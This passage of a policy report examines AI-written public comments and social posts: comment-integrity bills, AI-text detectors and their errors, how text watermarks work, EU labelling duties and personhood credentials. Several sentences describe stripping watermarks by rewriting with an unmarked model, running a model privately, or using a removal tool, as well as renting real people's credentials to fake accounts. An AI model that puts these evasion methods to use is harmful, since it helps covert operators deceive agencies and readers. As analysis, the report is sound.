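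Two opponents of the bill, the civil liberties group Oakland Privacy and the open-government group First Amendment Coalition, doubted that officials could tell which comments came from AI without questioning the people who sent them. Californians may speak at local meetings under an alias, so identity checks could take away that protection. The Coalition feared that an agency could declare an inconvenient requester to be an AI and ignore the request. The amendments reduce this risk but don't remove it, because somebody still has to decide how much participation is "ordinary". A journalist who uses AI to send the same records request to 400 cities, for example, is doing legitimate work at a volume few individuals reach.

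The law lets agencies use verification tools that AI companies must provide under another California statute, the AI Transparency Act. According to the committee's analysis, these tools detect whether a company's system produced or altered audio, images or video. Written comments are text, so the tools would help more with a fake speaker in a video meeting than with 20,000 emails.

### The federal bill

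In June 2026 Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana introduced the *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) to help agencies manage mass and computer-generated comments. It would require federal agencies to check, as far as possible, whether a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would also have to label mass comments where practicable, and could post a single sample with the number of matching submissions. The White House budget office would issue guidance within 240 days, and each agency would then need to publish a policy on computer-generated and mass comments. GAO asked the IRS for roughly the same kind of policy, but Treasury declined to adopt one.

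The bill defines a mass comment as part of an organised submission of "identical, or substantively identical" comments from different signatories. An association therefore couldn't avoid the label by having software reword its letter 20,000 times, as in case B. The label need not harm the signers, because the bill calls mass comments "a vital part of the regulatory process" and says it doesn't affect how agencies consider them. Similar letters from 20,000 unconnected tenants using chatbots wouldn't be an organised submission, but an agency might find it hard to distinguish them from one.

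Under the bill, a comment counts as computer-generated if software primarily generated its "substance". That is a better test than who chose the words. A tenant who supplies the facts and the objection has provided the substance, even if a chatbot chose most of the words, while someone who types "write a comment against this rule" and sends the result has not. But an agency sees only the finished text, and the two comments could look much the same. The bill doesn't ban either one, and it would have GAO study how to identify computer-generated comments and how common they are.

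The check for a human submitter is aimed at automated submissions and can miss false attribution. A worker paid to paste in stolen names would pass. A human assistant submitting a disabled person's comment would also pass, but software submitting the same comment might fail, even if the person had approved every word. The three residents who denied writing to the South Coast district needed a check that they had agreed to the comments sent in their names, whether a person or software submitted them.

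### Agencies' own changes

The South Coast district has considered creating a secure portal for comments and verifying the emails it already has more aggressively, and it is considering human verification for all submissions. Nader Afzalan, who teaches at Berkeley and runs a firm called The Triangle, suggests asking commenters for their postal code or about their stake in the issue, such as whether they cycle when the subject is a bike lane. The answers help officials interpret a comment even if AI drafted it, though commenters can lie.

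Each added safeguard deters some real people from commenting. Dylan Plummer, a Sierra Club campaigner who has pressed for an investigation of the Southern California emails, told Planning Magazine that more AI comments make all comments less credible, while new safeguards discourage people from taking part. He called it "a race to the bottom". An industry group that wants less public participation could gain even from fake comments that officials detect, if the agency responds by making it harder to comment.

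Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that may be AI-generated, according to a Bloomberg report excerpted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026). Discarding comments on that basis would be hard for a federal agency to reconcile with the IRS lawyers' view that it must consider unique comments regardless of how people wrote them. It would also remove the tenant's honest comment along with the firm's fake ones, and leave in any fake ones that a person typed.

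Using AI to read comments is more promising. *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (Lee, 2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to categorise comments and detect their sentiment. Unlike software that matches text, a language model can recognise that 3,000 differently worded letters make the same point. This restores much of the ability to group similar letters that the IRS loses when AI words each one differently.

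In GAO's own report, for example, staff used a language model to summarise public suggestions for the IRS's 2025–2026 work plan and identified five areas of concern, including housing affordability and retirement accounts. They added that a different approach using the same kind of model might identify additional themes. Missing some themes is acceptable when the aim is a general idea of what people want, but it is riskier in a rulemaking, where an agency can lose in court for failing to answer a single important point.

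Suppose one of the 3,000 similar letters comes from the engineer who found the error in the housing rule's fire-safety table, and the letter mentions the error only in its fourth paragraph. A tool that sorts letters into "support" and "oppose" would count the letter correctly but miss the only new information in the set. Agencies also have to show the reasoning behind their decisions, and Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, told Bloomberg that it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. IRS lawyers said they would need to assess whether AI analysis of comments meets the legal requirements. An agency could reduce the risk of missing new information by telling the model to list every distinct factual claim and where it appears, then having staff read those passages. That would take longer than sentiment scoring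 but far less time than reading 3,000 letters in full.

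## Can a rule rest on detecting, marking or labelling AI text?

Agencies that want to screen out AI-written comments and forums that ban AI-written posts need a way to recognise AI text. They can judge it by its style, check for a hidden mark from the model's provider, or require writers to label it. All three methods sort messages by how people produced the wording. The tenant who drafts one comment with a chatbot (case A) and the firm that runs 200 invented personas (case D) may use the same model.

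### How well software and people recognise AI text

Developers of an AI-text detector collect texts known to be written by people or by language models, and train a classifier to tell them apart by patterns in the wording. The detector therefore always infers a text's origin from its style. Readers notice some of these patterns too. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) mentions AI models' tendency to use sentences of the form "this isn't X, it's Y" and the word "quietly".

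A detector can do well on its developers' test set and much worse on the texts that a particular platform receives. Wu and colleagues report that EditLens, the detector used in the LinkedIn study, told human-written, AI-edited and AI-generated text apart with 90% accuracy in tests for its developers' paper. But it misjudged many of the study's posts from before ChatGPT.

Outside evaluations also differ. Wu and colleagues cite one in which certain detectors, including Pangram's, made few false positives (human texts wrongly flagged as AI). *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts* (Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit that found substantial false positives on real-world text. It also cites research in which detectors had more trouble with text that AI had edited than with text it had generated, which makes the tenant's half-rewritten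 draft one of the hardest kinds to classify. Detectors also remain weak on short texts.

The best-known test of AI detectors on second-language writers dates from 2023, which is old for this field. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven detectors on 91 essays written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average the detectors wrongly classed 61% of the essays as AI-generated, though they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth-graders. Many detectors of that time treated predictable wording as a sign of AI, and people writing in a second language tend to choose common words. After the researchers had ChatGPT enrich the vocabulary of the TOEFL essays, the false-positive rate fell to about 12%. Newer detectors may have fixed much of this, but an agency would need to test them on its own commenters before relying on them.

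Human readers aren't a good substitute. Joos and colleagues showed each of 214 participants four LinkedIn-style posts, one written by a person and three that a language model had altered. Asked whether a human had written each post without AI, participants were right in 49% of judgments, wrong in 38% and undecided in the rest. The researchers call this near chance, which slightly understates the readers' ability, since they judged 43% of the altered posts to be AI-written but only 22% of the human posts. They took another 43% of the altered posts for human writing. Asking the model not to sound like AI didn't hide its involvement. Readers spotted 45% of the posts made with that instruction, and 39% of those made with a plain request to refine the text.

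### What a perfect detector would find

Suppose a platform ran an error-free detector on 100,000 posts, of which 40,000 were AI-assisted. That share is close to the best-known estimate for long posts on LinkedIn. Suppose also that 200 of the posts came from a covert network that wrote them all with a language model. The detector would flag 40,000 posts, but only those 200, or 0.5%, would come from the network. The other 39,800 would come from people who had help with their wording. A team that could investigate 200 flagged posts a day would need 200 days to get through them and would find, on average, one covert post a day.

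A realistic detector would do almost as well. Suppose it caught 90% of the AI-assisted posts and wrongly flagged 6.6% of the other 60,000, which is EditLens's rate on the posts from before ChatGPT. It would flag 39,960 posts, of which 180 (0.45%) would be from the network. Eliminating every error would raise that share only to 0.5%. The share is low because the platform is looking for deception and the detector only identifies AI wording.

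Bayes' rule shows what controls the result:

P(covert | AI) = P(AI | covert) × P(covert) / P(AI)

Suppose a covert network writes all its posts with AI and produces 0.2% of the posts on a platform, while 40% of all posts are AI-written. The network then accounts for 0.5% of AI-written posts, so a post correctly flagged as AI-written is 2.5 times as likely to come from the network as a post picked at random. That ratio falls as more ordinary people write with AI.

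| AI-assisted posts per 100,000 | Posts that a perfect detector flags | Share of flagged posts from the network |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 40,000 | 40,000 | 0.5% |
| 80,000 | 80,000 | 0.25% |

When hardly anyone wrote with AI, a detector could have been a good way to find covert networks that did. The table also assumes that the network uses AI. If its employees wrote by hand, or copied real scholars' articles as the fake Burke Institute did, every figure in the last column would be zero, but the detector would still flag the same ordinary users.

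A detector is more useful where the rule is about wording, such as in a writing group whose members have agreed not to use AI. Moderators there want to find all 40,000 posts, so accuracy becomes the main concern again.

### How a text watermark works

A text watermark is a statistical pattern that a model provider builds into generated text so that software can recognise it later. Software that looks for the mark doesn't have to guess from style. Anthropic uses a version of SynthID-Text, a method that Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2024, and traces the underlying idea to a 2022 proposal by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. The method has four steps:

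1. The model writes one word at a time, each time choosing from a list of candidates that it rates as more or less likely. After "The weather today was cold and", both "overcast" and "grey" are likely, and "sugary" is not.
2. Where several candidates would do, an ordinary model settles the choice with a random number.
3. A watermarked model gets that number from a secret key combined with the few words that come before. "Overcast" still wins in some sentences and "grey" in others, so readers notice nothing.
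4. Somebody who has the key can later work out which choices it would have favoured, and check how well the text agrees with them.

A watermark is easier to detect in a longer passage, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose a passage contains 30 places where two words were equally good. Text written without the key will match it at about 15 of them by luck. Unedited watermarked text matches at all 30, which would happen by luck in about one text in a billion. If the user rewrites a third of those places, about 25 still match, and at least that many would match by luck in only about one text in 6,000. If the passage has six such places, a perfect match is much weaker evidence, because one unmarked text in 64 would match perfectly by luck. Real systems score words in a more complicated way, but they also need enough of these choices.

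Some text leaves little choice of words. Anthropic gives the example of a sentence naming Isaac Newton's *Principia*, where the next word has to be "Mathematica". Computer code is often just as constrained. When Claude, Anthropic's model, only corrects someone's grammar, the mark can exist only in the corrections, and there may be too few of them for it to be detected. But Claude chooses every word of a translation, so the mark is fully present. A tenant who writes a complaint in Spanish and has Claude translate it will submit a marked letter, even though every fact and argument in it is the tenant's own.

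Google DeepMind served a watermarked model to some Gemini users to test the method's effect on quality, and found no significant difference in thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The limits on what a mark can prove matter more for authenticity rules. According to Anthropic, a mark shows only that Claude was probably involved. It doesn't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited, and it carries no information about the user. An agency that found Claude's mark in 20,000 letters would learn that Claude had probably helped write them, but not whether anybody had approved them.

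### Where the marks are missing

Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for all the company's newest models, in its own products and through cloud providers, with some gaps among older models. Massin (2026), in *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice on Transparency*, describes SynthID as part of Google's work on showing how content was made. OpenAI lagged on text, as its watermarking efforts in August were mainly for images and audio, according to Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026).

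All three companies have signed the European Union's voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI content, which had 266 signatories by mid-November, according to the European Commission. The code requires watermarks in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, according to the law firm Freshfields. That is roughly 150 English words. Posts by the heaviest AI users in the LinkedIn study averaged 173 words, so many ordinary posts are near or below the threshold, as are most replies.

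An operator can remove a watermark by completely rewriting the text, and a second, unmarked model can do the rewriting. Light editing usually leaves enough of the pattern to detect. An operator can also run a model on private equipment and switch off any watermark, or write without AI. CREATe, a university research centre, reports that the developer Guillaume Meyer dislikes how Claude does watermarking and so has released a tool that he says strips its mark.

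The tenant has no reason to go to this trouble. A search for marks would therefore find mostly honest users and some careless operators, and the share of flags that matter could be even lower than the 0.5% in the example. The absence of a mark would prove nothing about who was speaking.

Few people can run such a search now. Anthropic offers its text detector in a private preview to regulators, police, journalists, researchers and some other organisations, and to companies that must check their own output. Each provider has its own key, so an agency would have to use several detectors to check one letter.

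### Objections to Claude's watermark

Anthropic's watermark announcement in August 2026 annoyed many users. In *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector. It Got An AI Scarlet Letter*, Masnick (2026) thought they were right to be upset, but mostly for the wrong reasons. He had no sympathy for people who feared they could no longer cheat, and little for those who feared the watermark would lead to worse word choices. He worried mainly about false accusations. People use AI for everything from checking an article to writing all of it, but a watermark shows only whether a text "did use AI at all", so people hostile to any use of AI could treat it as proof of cheating.

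Masnick also argued that the EU had legislated against deepfakes, a threat he thinks has been largely overhyped. Covert networks do make fake videos, as Meta's description of invented journalists in the Pakistani military's operation shows. But investigators found such networks through their accounts, which supports his view that marking text is a poor way to catch them. His fear that people will use AI detectors to accuse others is premature while Anthropic restricts access to its detector, though anyone can already use a commercial one, and those also make mistakes.

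He also notes that Anthropic marks more text than the EU requires, because the law exempts text that a model only corrects or translates. He accepts that separating these uses from full drafting would be complicated. Anthropic says it applies the mark worldwide because it has no durable way to limit it by region, but he is less persuaded by this, since many companies restrict services by country.

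### What Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act is the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, and Article 50 sets out its transparency duties. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the article in detail, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. Three of its duties bear on authenticity:

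- Under Article 50(1), companies that provide AI systems must design them so that people dealing directly with a system know it is AI.
- Under Article 50(2), providers must mark generated text, images, audio and video so that software can detect the mark.
- Under Article 50(4), those who use AI professionally must label certain published text, as well as deepfakes.

The duties began to apply on 2 August 2026, and all of them are now in force. An amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gave providers whose systems were already on the market more time to mark their output. Their deadline was 2 December, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). Breaking the rules can cost a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

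The marking duty does not apply to standard editing or to changes that don't alter the substance. The Commission exempts grammar correction, minor polishing and translation, but not summaries or rewriting that changes the style, structure and meaning. The tenant's Spanish letter therefore needs no mark under EU law, though Claude adds one. The Commission also says marking and detection focus on how content came about, "not on who created the content", whereas authenticity rules are mainly about who created it.

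The labelling duty in Article 50(4) covers AI-generated or AI-altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest, such as politics, public administration, health or the environment. A post about a rent cap would qualify. People acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity are exempt, so a tenant can post an AI-drafted comment about the cap without a label. A property consultant who posts about it for business reasons might need one.

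The consultant can avoid the label if a human has reviewed the text or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. According to the Commission, the reviewer needs relevant knowledge and must at least check the facts, so a spell-check or cursory approval is not enough. The name or role of whoever is responsible should be easy to find, with contact details.

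This exception resembles the older norms of ghostwriting. It excuses AI wording when a responsible person has read the message and answers for it, which is most of the difference between assisted speech and text that nobody answers for. Reviewers have to do more than those norms usually required, since few people who sign form letters check the facts in them. A covert firm would have difficulty using the exception, because even if its employees reviewed every post by its invented personas, it would still have to identify itself as the publisher.

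### A law about bots

California's bot disclosure law, Senate Bill 1001, in force since July 2019, is narrower. It bans using a bot to communicate with a person in California online with intent to mislead them about its artificial identity. The ban applies only if the bot's user is also knowingly deceiving the person about the content of the communication, in order to sell something or influence a vote in an election. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. The law defines a bot as an automated online account for which all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person.

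This law was written before chatbots were common, and it applies according to who operates the account, not who chose the words. A person who pastes in a chatbot's draft is therefore not a bot. Article 50(1) is similar in that respect. The Commission's guidelines go further on AI agents, which should tell the people they deal with both that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. The table applies both laws to the five cases, assuming the laws cover the people involved.

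| Case | Must somebody label or disclose AI under Article 50? | Does California's bot law apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A: tenant's own comment | No, the use is personal | No, a person is posting |
| B: 20,000 letters, each approved | Probably not, if they are private correspondence | No, rulemaking is neither a sale nor an election |
| C: 20,000 letters, none approved | Probably not, for the same reason | No, for the same reason |
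| D: 200 invented personas | Yes, for posts on matters of public interest | Only if software runs the accounts to sell something or sway an election |
| E: agent posting daily | Yes, at least when the agent converses with people | Only if the owner means to deceive people to make a sale or sway an election |

Neither law requires disclosure in case C, the clearest fraud in the table, because the wrong there is using people's names without permission. In case D, European authorities can penalize a firm under Article 50 if they identify it, but a firm whose employees wrote the posts by hand would not have to label them.

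### Do readers penalise AI writing?

The experiment by Joos and colleagues also measured how people react to AI-altered posts when they haven't been told about the AI. The researchers took six LinkedIn posts from before 2020 and had two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemma3:4b, rework each one using four prompts. Participants rated posts for trustworthiness and transparency on five-point scales before they had any reason to think about authorship. The researchers had preregistered the prediction that the altered posts would score higher because they would be clearer.

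Altered posts scored 0.016 points higher on trustworthiness (95% confidence interval −0.093 to 0.125) and 0.013 points higher on transparency (−0.113 to 0.139), and neither difference was statistically detectable. Any average effect in either direction is therefore probably smaller than about a seventh of a point. The study used only six original posts, so the result may not carry over to political arguments or letters to an agency.

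The averages hid a difference between prompts. Posts made with a prompt asking the model to insert an idea the author had not included scored about 0.23 points higher on trustworthiness, and 0.24 on transparency, than posts made with a prompt asking it only to refine the text. Readers couldn't know that the model had made up the addition. A detail that a chatbot invents for a tenant's comment may well make the comment more convincing.

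No post in this experiment carried a label, so it shows the effect of using AI, not of disclosing it. Studies of disclosure more often find a penalty. Joos and colleagues describe a 2019 experiment by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues on Airbnb profiles, all written by people. Participants trusted hosts less when a label suggested that the host had used an AI writing assistant. Wu and colleagues cite experiments in which people judged messages and their senders more harshly when they believed AI had helped. They also cite research in which AI labels reduced engagement on TikTok and made people less willing to share news headlines, even when the headlines were true or a human had written them.

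The penalty does not always appear. In a larger 2024 experiment, Li and Yang put AI labels on both human and AI-generated content and found no significant effect on credibility. In the Airbnb research, participants showed distrust when they believed the profiles were a mixture of human and AI writing, but not when they believed AI had written them all. That would fit the idea that readers penalise a person for seeming to put in less effort than others, though other explanations are possible.

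Together, the studies suggest that writers risk more by admitting to AI help than by using it. The comparison is loose because the experiments used different texts and measures. A single experiment that varied both the label and the actual use of AI in political posts would provide firmer evidence.

### Who bears the cost of a label

If readers trust writers less for admitting to AI help, a labelling rule gives honest writers a reason to keep quiet. Suppose a writer loses 5 points of trust on a 100-point scale by disclosing AI help, and 30 by hiding it and being exposed. If the chance of exposure is one in ten, a writer who hides it loses 3 points on average, less than one who discloses it. Disclosure is the better choice only when the chance of exposure is above one in six, and readers and detectors are both too unreliable to make exposure likely. The complaints about Vanderbilt's condolence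 email illustrate this incentive to keep quiet.

Many people will label AI text because they are conscientious or afraid of breaking a rule. But someone covertly running 200 invented personas has little to lose by leaving the label off. They are already lying about who is speaking, and a missing label adds little to the punishment if the platform finds the network.

The result can mislead readers. If half of the 39,800 honest AI users in the 100,000-post example add a label and the covert network doesn't, none of the 19,900 labelled posts comes from the network. Its 200 posts are among the 80,100 without labels, which some readers will take for human writing. In this example, a label is evidence that the writer is *not* part of the network, yet readers trust the labelled posts less.

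Second-language writers are likely to bear much of this burden if they depend on AI more than other people do. A native speaker who doesn't need help can comply by doing nothing, while someone who uses a chatbot to put a sound argument into good English must either accept the penalty or break the rule.

### The case for disclosure

Labels can still give readers information they can't get any other way. Joos and colleagues conclude that, because people can't detect AI alterations unaided, transparency has to come from the author or the platform. If writers used labels honestly, an official could tell a letter drafted by a chatbot from one that someone spent a weekend writing, and could still take the second writer's effort into account.

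Labelling might also make AI help seem ordinary. People accept ghostwritten speeches partly because they know that leaders use speechwriters. If most people who used a chatbot admitted it, readers would learn how common it is, and the penalty for admitting it might fall. The tenant would then have less to lose by being open, though covert actors would be no more honest than before.

The case for labelling is strongest when no person is choosing what to post. If the agent in case E is labelled, readers know that its owner may not have read today's post, so they learn about who is acting as well as about the wording. The owner can't easily call this a private matter of style, since readers who reply may think they are talking to the owner. X already requires such labels for automated accounts, and Article 50(1) now puts a related duty on the companies that supply the agents.

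A specific label would do less damage than a general one to people who write with help. Masnick points to a site that rates AI use on a scale from one to five. Joos and colleagues propose four stages: using AI only to plan a post, having it rework a human draft, letting it add ideas of its own, and having it write a full post from minimal input. An agency that relies on a commenter's facts should care most about the third stage. A tenant could willingly write "translated from Spanish with AI", because that shows the official how the letter was written without suggesting that a machine made up the complaint.

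## Would proof that each speaker is a real person be enough?

Detectors, watermarks and labels all concern the wording. A platform or agency could instead check for a person, using an account check or a message check. An account check establishes that a real person holds an account, and perhaps that they hold only one. Proof of personhood is an account check, and it can work with or without revealing who the person is. A message check establishes that the person named on a particular message approved it. The British Parliament's petition site does a simple message check by emailing each signer a confirmation link.

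Verifying that each account belongs to a real person makes it harder for a firm to invent 200 people, but an association could still put real people's names on letters they have never seen. Checking the messages too makes that harder.

### What each check proves

Confirming a phone number or email address proves only that the user controls it. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that neither is scarce enough to show that two accounts belong to two people.

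Many sites therefore ask for a government identity document and a matching selfie. This is weaker evidence than it used to be, because AI tools can produce a realistic selfie of someone holding a fake driving licence, and fraudsters can buy photos of real people holding up their passports. When the check does work, it reveals the user's identity to the site, which only needed to know that the user is a real person.

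A biometric check compares part of someone's body with the records of people who have already enrolled. World ID, the best-known system, scans people's irises with a device called the Orb so that nobody can enrol twice. By World's own count, about 18 million people had enrolled, or roughly one person in 450 worldwide (Porcelli, 2026, *Clear Human Web*).

Adler and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Microsoft, proposed a more private option called a personhood credential, a digital certificate showing only that its holder is a person. A trusted issuer, such as a government that already assigns tax numbers, gives each person at most one. Each site sees a different pseudonym for the same holder. A forum can recognise someone who tries to register twice, but it can't work out what that person does elsewhere, even by working with other sites and the issuer. The proposal relies on AI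 being unable to turn up in person or forge advanced cryptography.

| Check | What passing it shows | Does it limit accounts per person? | Does the site learn a name? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email or phone | Control of an inbox or number | Barely | Not necessarily |
| Government ID and selfie | A match with a document, unless someone faked it | Yes, if the checker looks for repeats | Often |
| Iris scan | A body that has not enrolled before | Yes | No |
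| Personhood credential | An issuer has checked that this is a person | Yes, up to the issuer's limit | No |

### What people have built since 2024

Porcelli describes how these parts could work together in the European Union, where every member state must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. A person would show the wallet to an issuer and receive a batch of anonymous tokens. The issuer signs the tokens without seeing them, much as a clerk could stamp a page through a sealed envelope lined with carbon paper. The person's browser then gives one token to each website that asks. The website can verify the signature but can't tell whose token it is, and the issuer couldn't recognise it either.

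How well this limits fake people depends on how many tokens each person can get. Suppose a forum asks for one token per new account. If each person gets 30 tokens a month, seven people can open 200 accounts in a month. If each person gets only one, the firm in case D needs 200 people, or 100 if the forum accepts two issuers that each give one token. Adler and colleagues accept the looser limit that comes with having several issuers because a single issuer would have too much power.

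The strict version isn't available yet. Porcelli writes that under the wallets' current design, a user can delete the pseudonym an issuer knows them by and create another, which would get them a new batch of tokens. Apple and Cloudflare already use the underlying token system, Privacy Pass, but their tokens are proof of a device or a solved puzzle, not of a person.

World has made more progress with consumers. The World Foundation sold $52 million of its own cryptocurrency to expand World ID across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign (Dina, 2026, *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure*). Adler and colleagues had warned that linking a personhood system to a cryptocurrency could complicate the financial relationship between the issuer and the people it certifies.

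### What platforms have tried

After the University of Zurich secretly experimented on Reddit users, the site promised in 2025 to check that users were human. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, said it would also need to know in some places whether they were adults, but "we never want to know your name" (Social Media Today).

PPC Land describes the options for Reddit's checks on suspicious accounts and what each would show. A passkey, a login that a person unlocks on their own device, shows that somebody probably performed a physical action, but one person could do this for many accounts. A service such as World ID could show that each account belongs to a different person. Reddit calls government ID services the "least secure, least private, and least preferred" option and would use them only where the law requires it, as in the United Kingdom and Australia. The Zurich researchers could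 easily have passed a passkey check, since they said a person reviewed every comment before posting it.

LinkedIn's checks are more closely tied to people's real names and jobs. More than 100 million members have added some form of verification, according to *LinkedIn's profile verification push is accelerating*. About 60% of them confirmed a workplace, typically through a company email address, and only about 27% showed a government ID, or roughly 3% of LinkedIn's billion or so members. The workplace check might not stop a dishonest firm that controls its own email domain, because a company address shows only that the firm issued it. LinkedIn also requires people who claim senior titles such as managing director to verify them, according to Help Net Security's *LinkedIn expands company verification, mandates workplace checks for certain roles*.

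X has relied more on behaviour. In February 2026 its head of product, Nikita Bier, warned that X would probably suspend any account if "a human is not tapping on the screen" (Social Media Today). X later removed 42,000 accounts that used chatbots to automate replies (Search Engine Journal). To stop scammers from using hijacked accounts, X also planned to lock any account that mentioned cryptocurrency for the first time until its owner passed verification (Kirui, 2026, *Posting Crypto on X for the First Time?*). Meta gives badges to creators and businesses that prove their identity, and in 2024 it announced a test of video selfies for people locked out of their accounts (Biometric Update).

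There is little evidence of how well these checks keep out fake accounts. LinkedIn says verified members get up to 60% more profile views and 50% more engagement on their posts (TechRadar's *LinkedIn wants every user to be verified*). But members who verify are probably more active and better connected anyway, and the figures measure attention rather than deception. Reddit removes about 100,000 accounts a day, but it was already doing so before the new checks. Bier's statement that the cryptocurrency lock "should kill 99% of the incentive" was a prediction.

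### Running the five cases through the checks

The table applies if the account check limits each person to one account, or one comment per proposed rule, and the message check requires the named person to confirm each text.

| Case | Account check | Message check |
|---|---|---|
| A: tenant's own comment | Passes | Passes |
| B: 20,000 letters, each approved | Passes | Passes |
| C: 20,000 letters, none approved | Blocks nearly all, if every letter needs its own proof | Blocks them, if the request reaches the named person |
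| D: 200 invented personas | Limits the firm to the people it can recruit | Passes, because the firm can confirm its own messages |
| E: agent posting daily | Passes | Blocks unattended posts, unless the agent can confirm them |

An account check helps most in case D, where a firm with 20 employees could run only 20 personas on a site instead of 200. A message check alone would barely slow the firm down, because the firm controls the inboxes of the people it invented and could click all 200 links.

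Case C is more complicated because a personhood credential carries no name. One of the association's employees could use a valid credential to submit a letter signed with a stranger's name. If the account check allowed only one comment per credential, 20 employees could still send 20 such letters, but not 20,000.

A confirmation message could catch each forged letter, but only if it reaches the person named as the sender. Gary Simrill received a form letter in a friend's name with an unfamiliar address, and a link sent to that address would probably not have reached the friend. The agency needs a contact detail that it knows belongs to the named person, and getting one may mean asking for identity documents.

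People are more likely to respond to a confirmation link if it arrives while they are still submitting the comment. The South Coast air district asked people to confirm their emails only after the emails had arrived, and many didn't reply. If it had counted silence as a denial, it would have discarded any genuine emails from those people.

Neither check settles case B. Together they could show that 20,000 people exist and approved their letters, but not whether the software's varied wording misled the officials who read them. In case E, an agent with access to its owner's email could click the confirmation link itself. Porcelli's design deliberately lets software act for a person, within that person's allowance of tokens. Adler and colleagues see an advantage in linking agents to people: a site could suspend the owner of a misbehaving agent without learning the owner's name. It would still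 be unclear whether an owner's blanket permission counts as approval of each post.

### Renting out a real person

Real people can sell their proof of being human. Porcelli cites Idena, a system that tested whether its members were human. Members' keys still ended up rented to "puppeteers". If a site doesn't limit how often people can use a credential, Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people pass the check and then hand their accounts to bots. Making credentials expire regularly and repeating the check would make this harder, because the seller would have to keep coming back.

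If each rented approval cost $5, buying 8.5 million of them, the number of fake comments from the broadband industry's 2017 campaign, would cost $42.5 million, about ten times what the campaign spent. Approvals for 20,000 letters to a regional agency would cost $100,000, and proofs for 200 personas would cost $1,000. Personhood checks would therefore probably do much more against enormous floods than against small, well-funded operations. A credential also wouldn't show who was paying its holder. The freelancers in Africa who posted for Russian operations from their own established accounts could have passed both checks.

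### The value of speaking without a name

In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a proposed school tax in Westerville, Ohio. Some carried her name, but others were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her $100 because state law required campaign leaflets to identify the person responsible. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the Supreme Court ruled that the law violated the First Amendment. In a passage that Adler and colleagues quote, the Court called anonymous speech "an honorable tradition of advocacy and of dissent". It reasoned that Ohio could punish fraud directly without banning every unsigned leaflet.

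The case also shows how a strict authenticity rule could prohibit protected speech. McIntyre acted largely on her own, so a reader of the unsigned leaflets could have overestimated how many parents were behind them.

The decision limits governments, not private companies, so a platform may insist on real names. Governments may also require names in some settings. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), the Court held that Washington State could generally disclose who had signed a referendum petition, partly because disclosure helps expose invalid signatures. Enough signatures on such a petition force a public vote. A comment on a regulation only gives an agency views and arguments, so in that respect it seems closer to McIntyre's leaflet.

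The federal government's comment website already accepts anonymous comments, as GAO notes. This protects a tenant who fears the landlord or an employee who knows about a safety problem at work. Unsigned comments also don't involve the false use of anyone's name, though officials can't tell whether ten of them came from ten people.

### Who would drop out

About 850 million people have no official identity document, according to Adler and colleagues, and refugees may struggle to get or keep a credential. The people most affected by a rule about refugee housing or homeless shelters could be among the least able to pass the check. Adler and colleagues suggest that credentials based on other evidence might reach people whom identity checks now exclude, but they also warn that a hostile government could suppress dissent by limiting access to credentials. In Porcelli's design, a state that revoked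 someone's identity data would stop them from getting new tokens, though tokens they already held would work until they expired.

Checking identities also creates records that someone could steal or leak. In February 2026, researchers found about 53 megabytes of unprotected source code belonging to Persona, one of the companies that check IDs for LinkedIn, according to TechSpective (2026). Code is less sensitive than passport scans, but the lapse raises doubts about how well the company protects such documents. Porcelli cites research on US states that require age checks, where one provider serves over 60% of the sites that verify. That provider often requires face photos, government IDs and the name of the site the person is visiting.

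Biometric systems vary in how much user data they expose. *BioBind* (2026), a proposal for tying biometric checks more securely to credentials, reports that World ID's official face check runs on the user's phone. A draft design for renewing the check would use a protected part of a cloud server, which would have access to the raw biometric data.

Some people will stay silent even if the system works as promised. PPC Land reported that several Reddit users said they would leave over any mandatory ID check. One said she had lost an Instagram account after being mistaken for a bot, and that sending in videos of herself hadn't restored it. Reddit also uses user reports to decide which accounts look suspicious, so people could force someone with an unpopular opinion through a check by reporting them.

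Suppose an agency would receive 10,000 genuine comments and 2,000 fake ones. A check that blocks 95% of the fakes but deters 15% of the genuine commenters would remove 1,900 fake comments and lose 1,500 real ones. That might be worthwhile if the agency only wanted a head count, though the count would underrepresent people wary of the check. If the agency wants arguments, the check does more harm than good, because a fake comment that repeats a known point takes little effort to handle once software has grouped it, while a lost genuine comment might have contained something new.

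### Confirming a message without publishing a name

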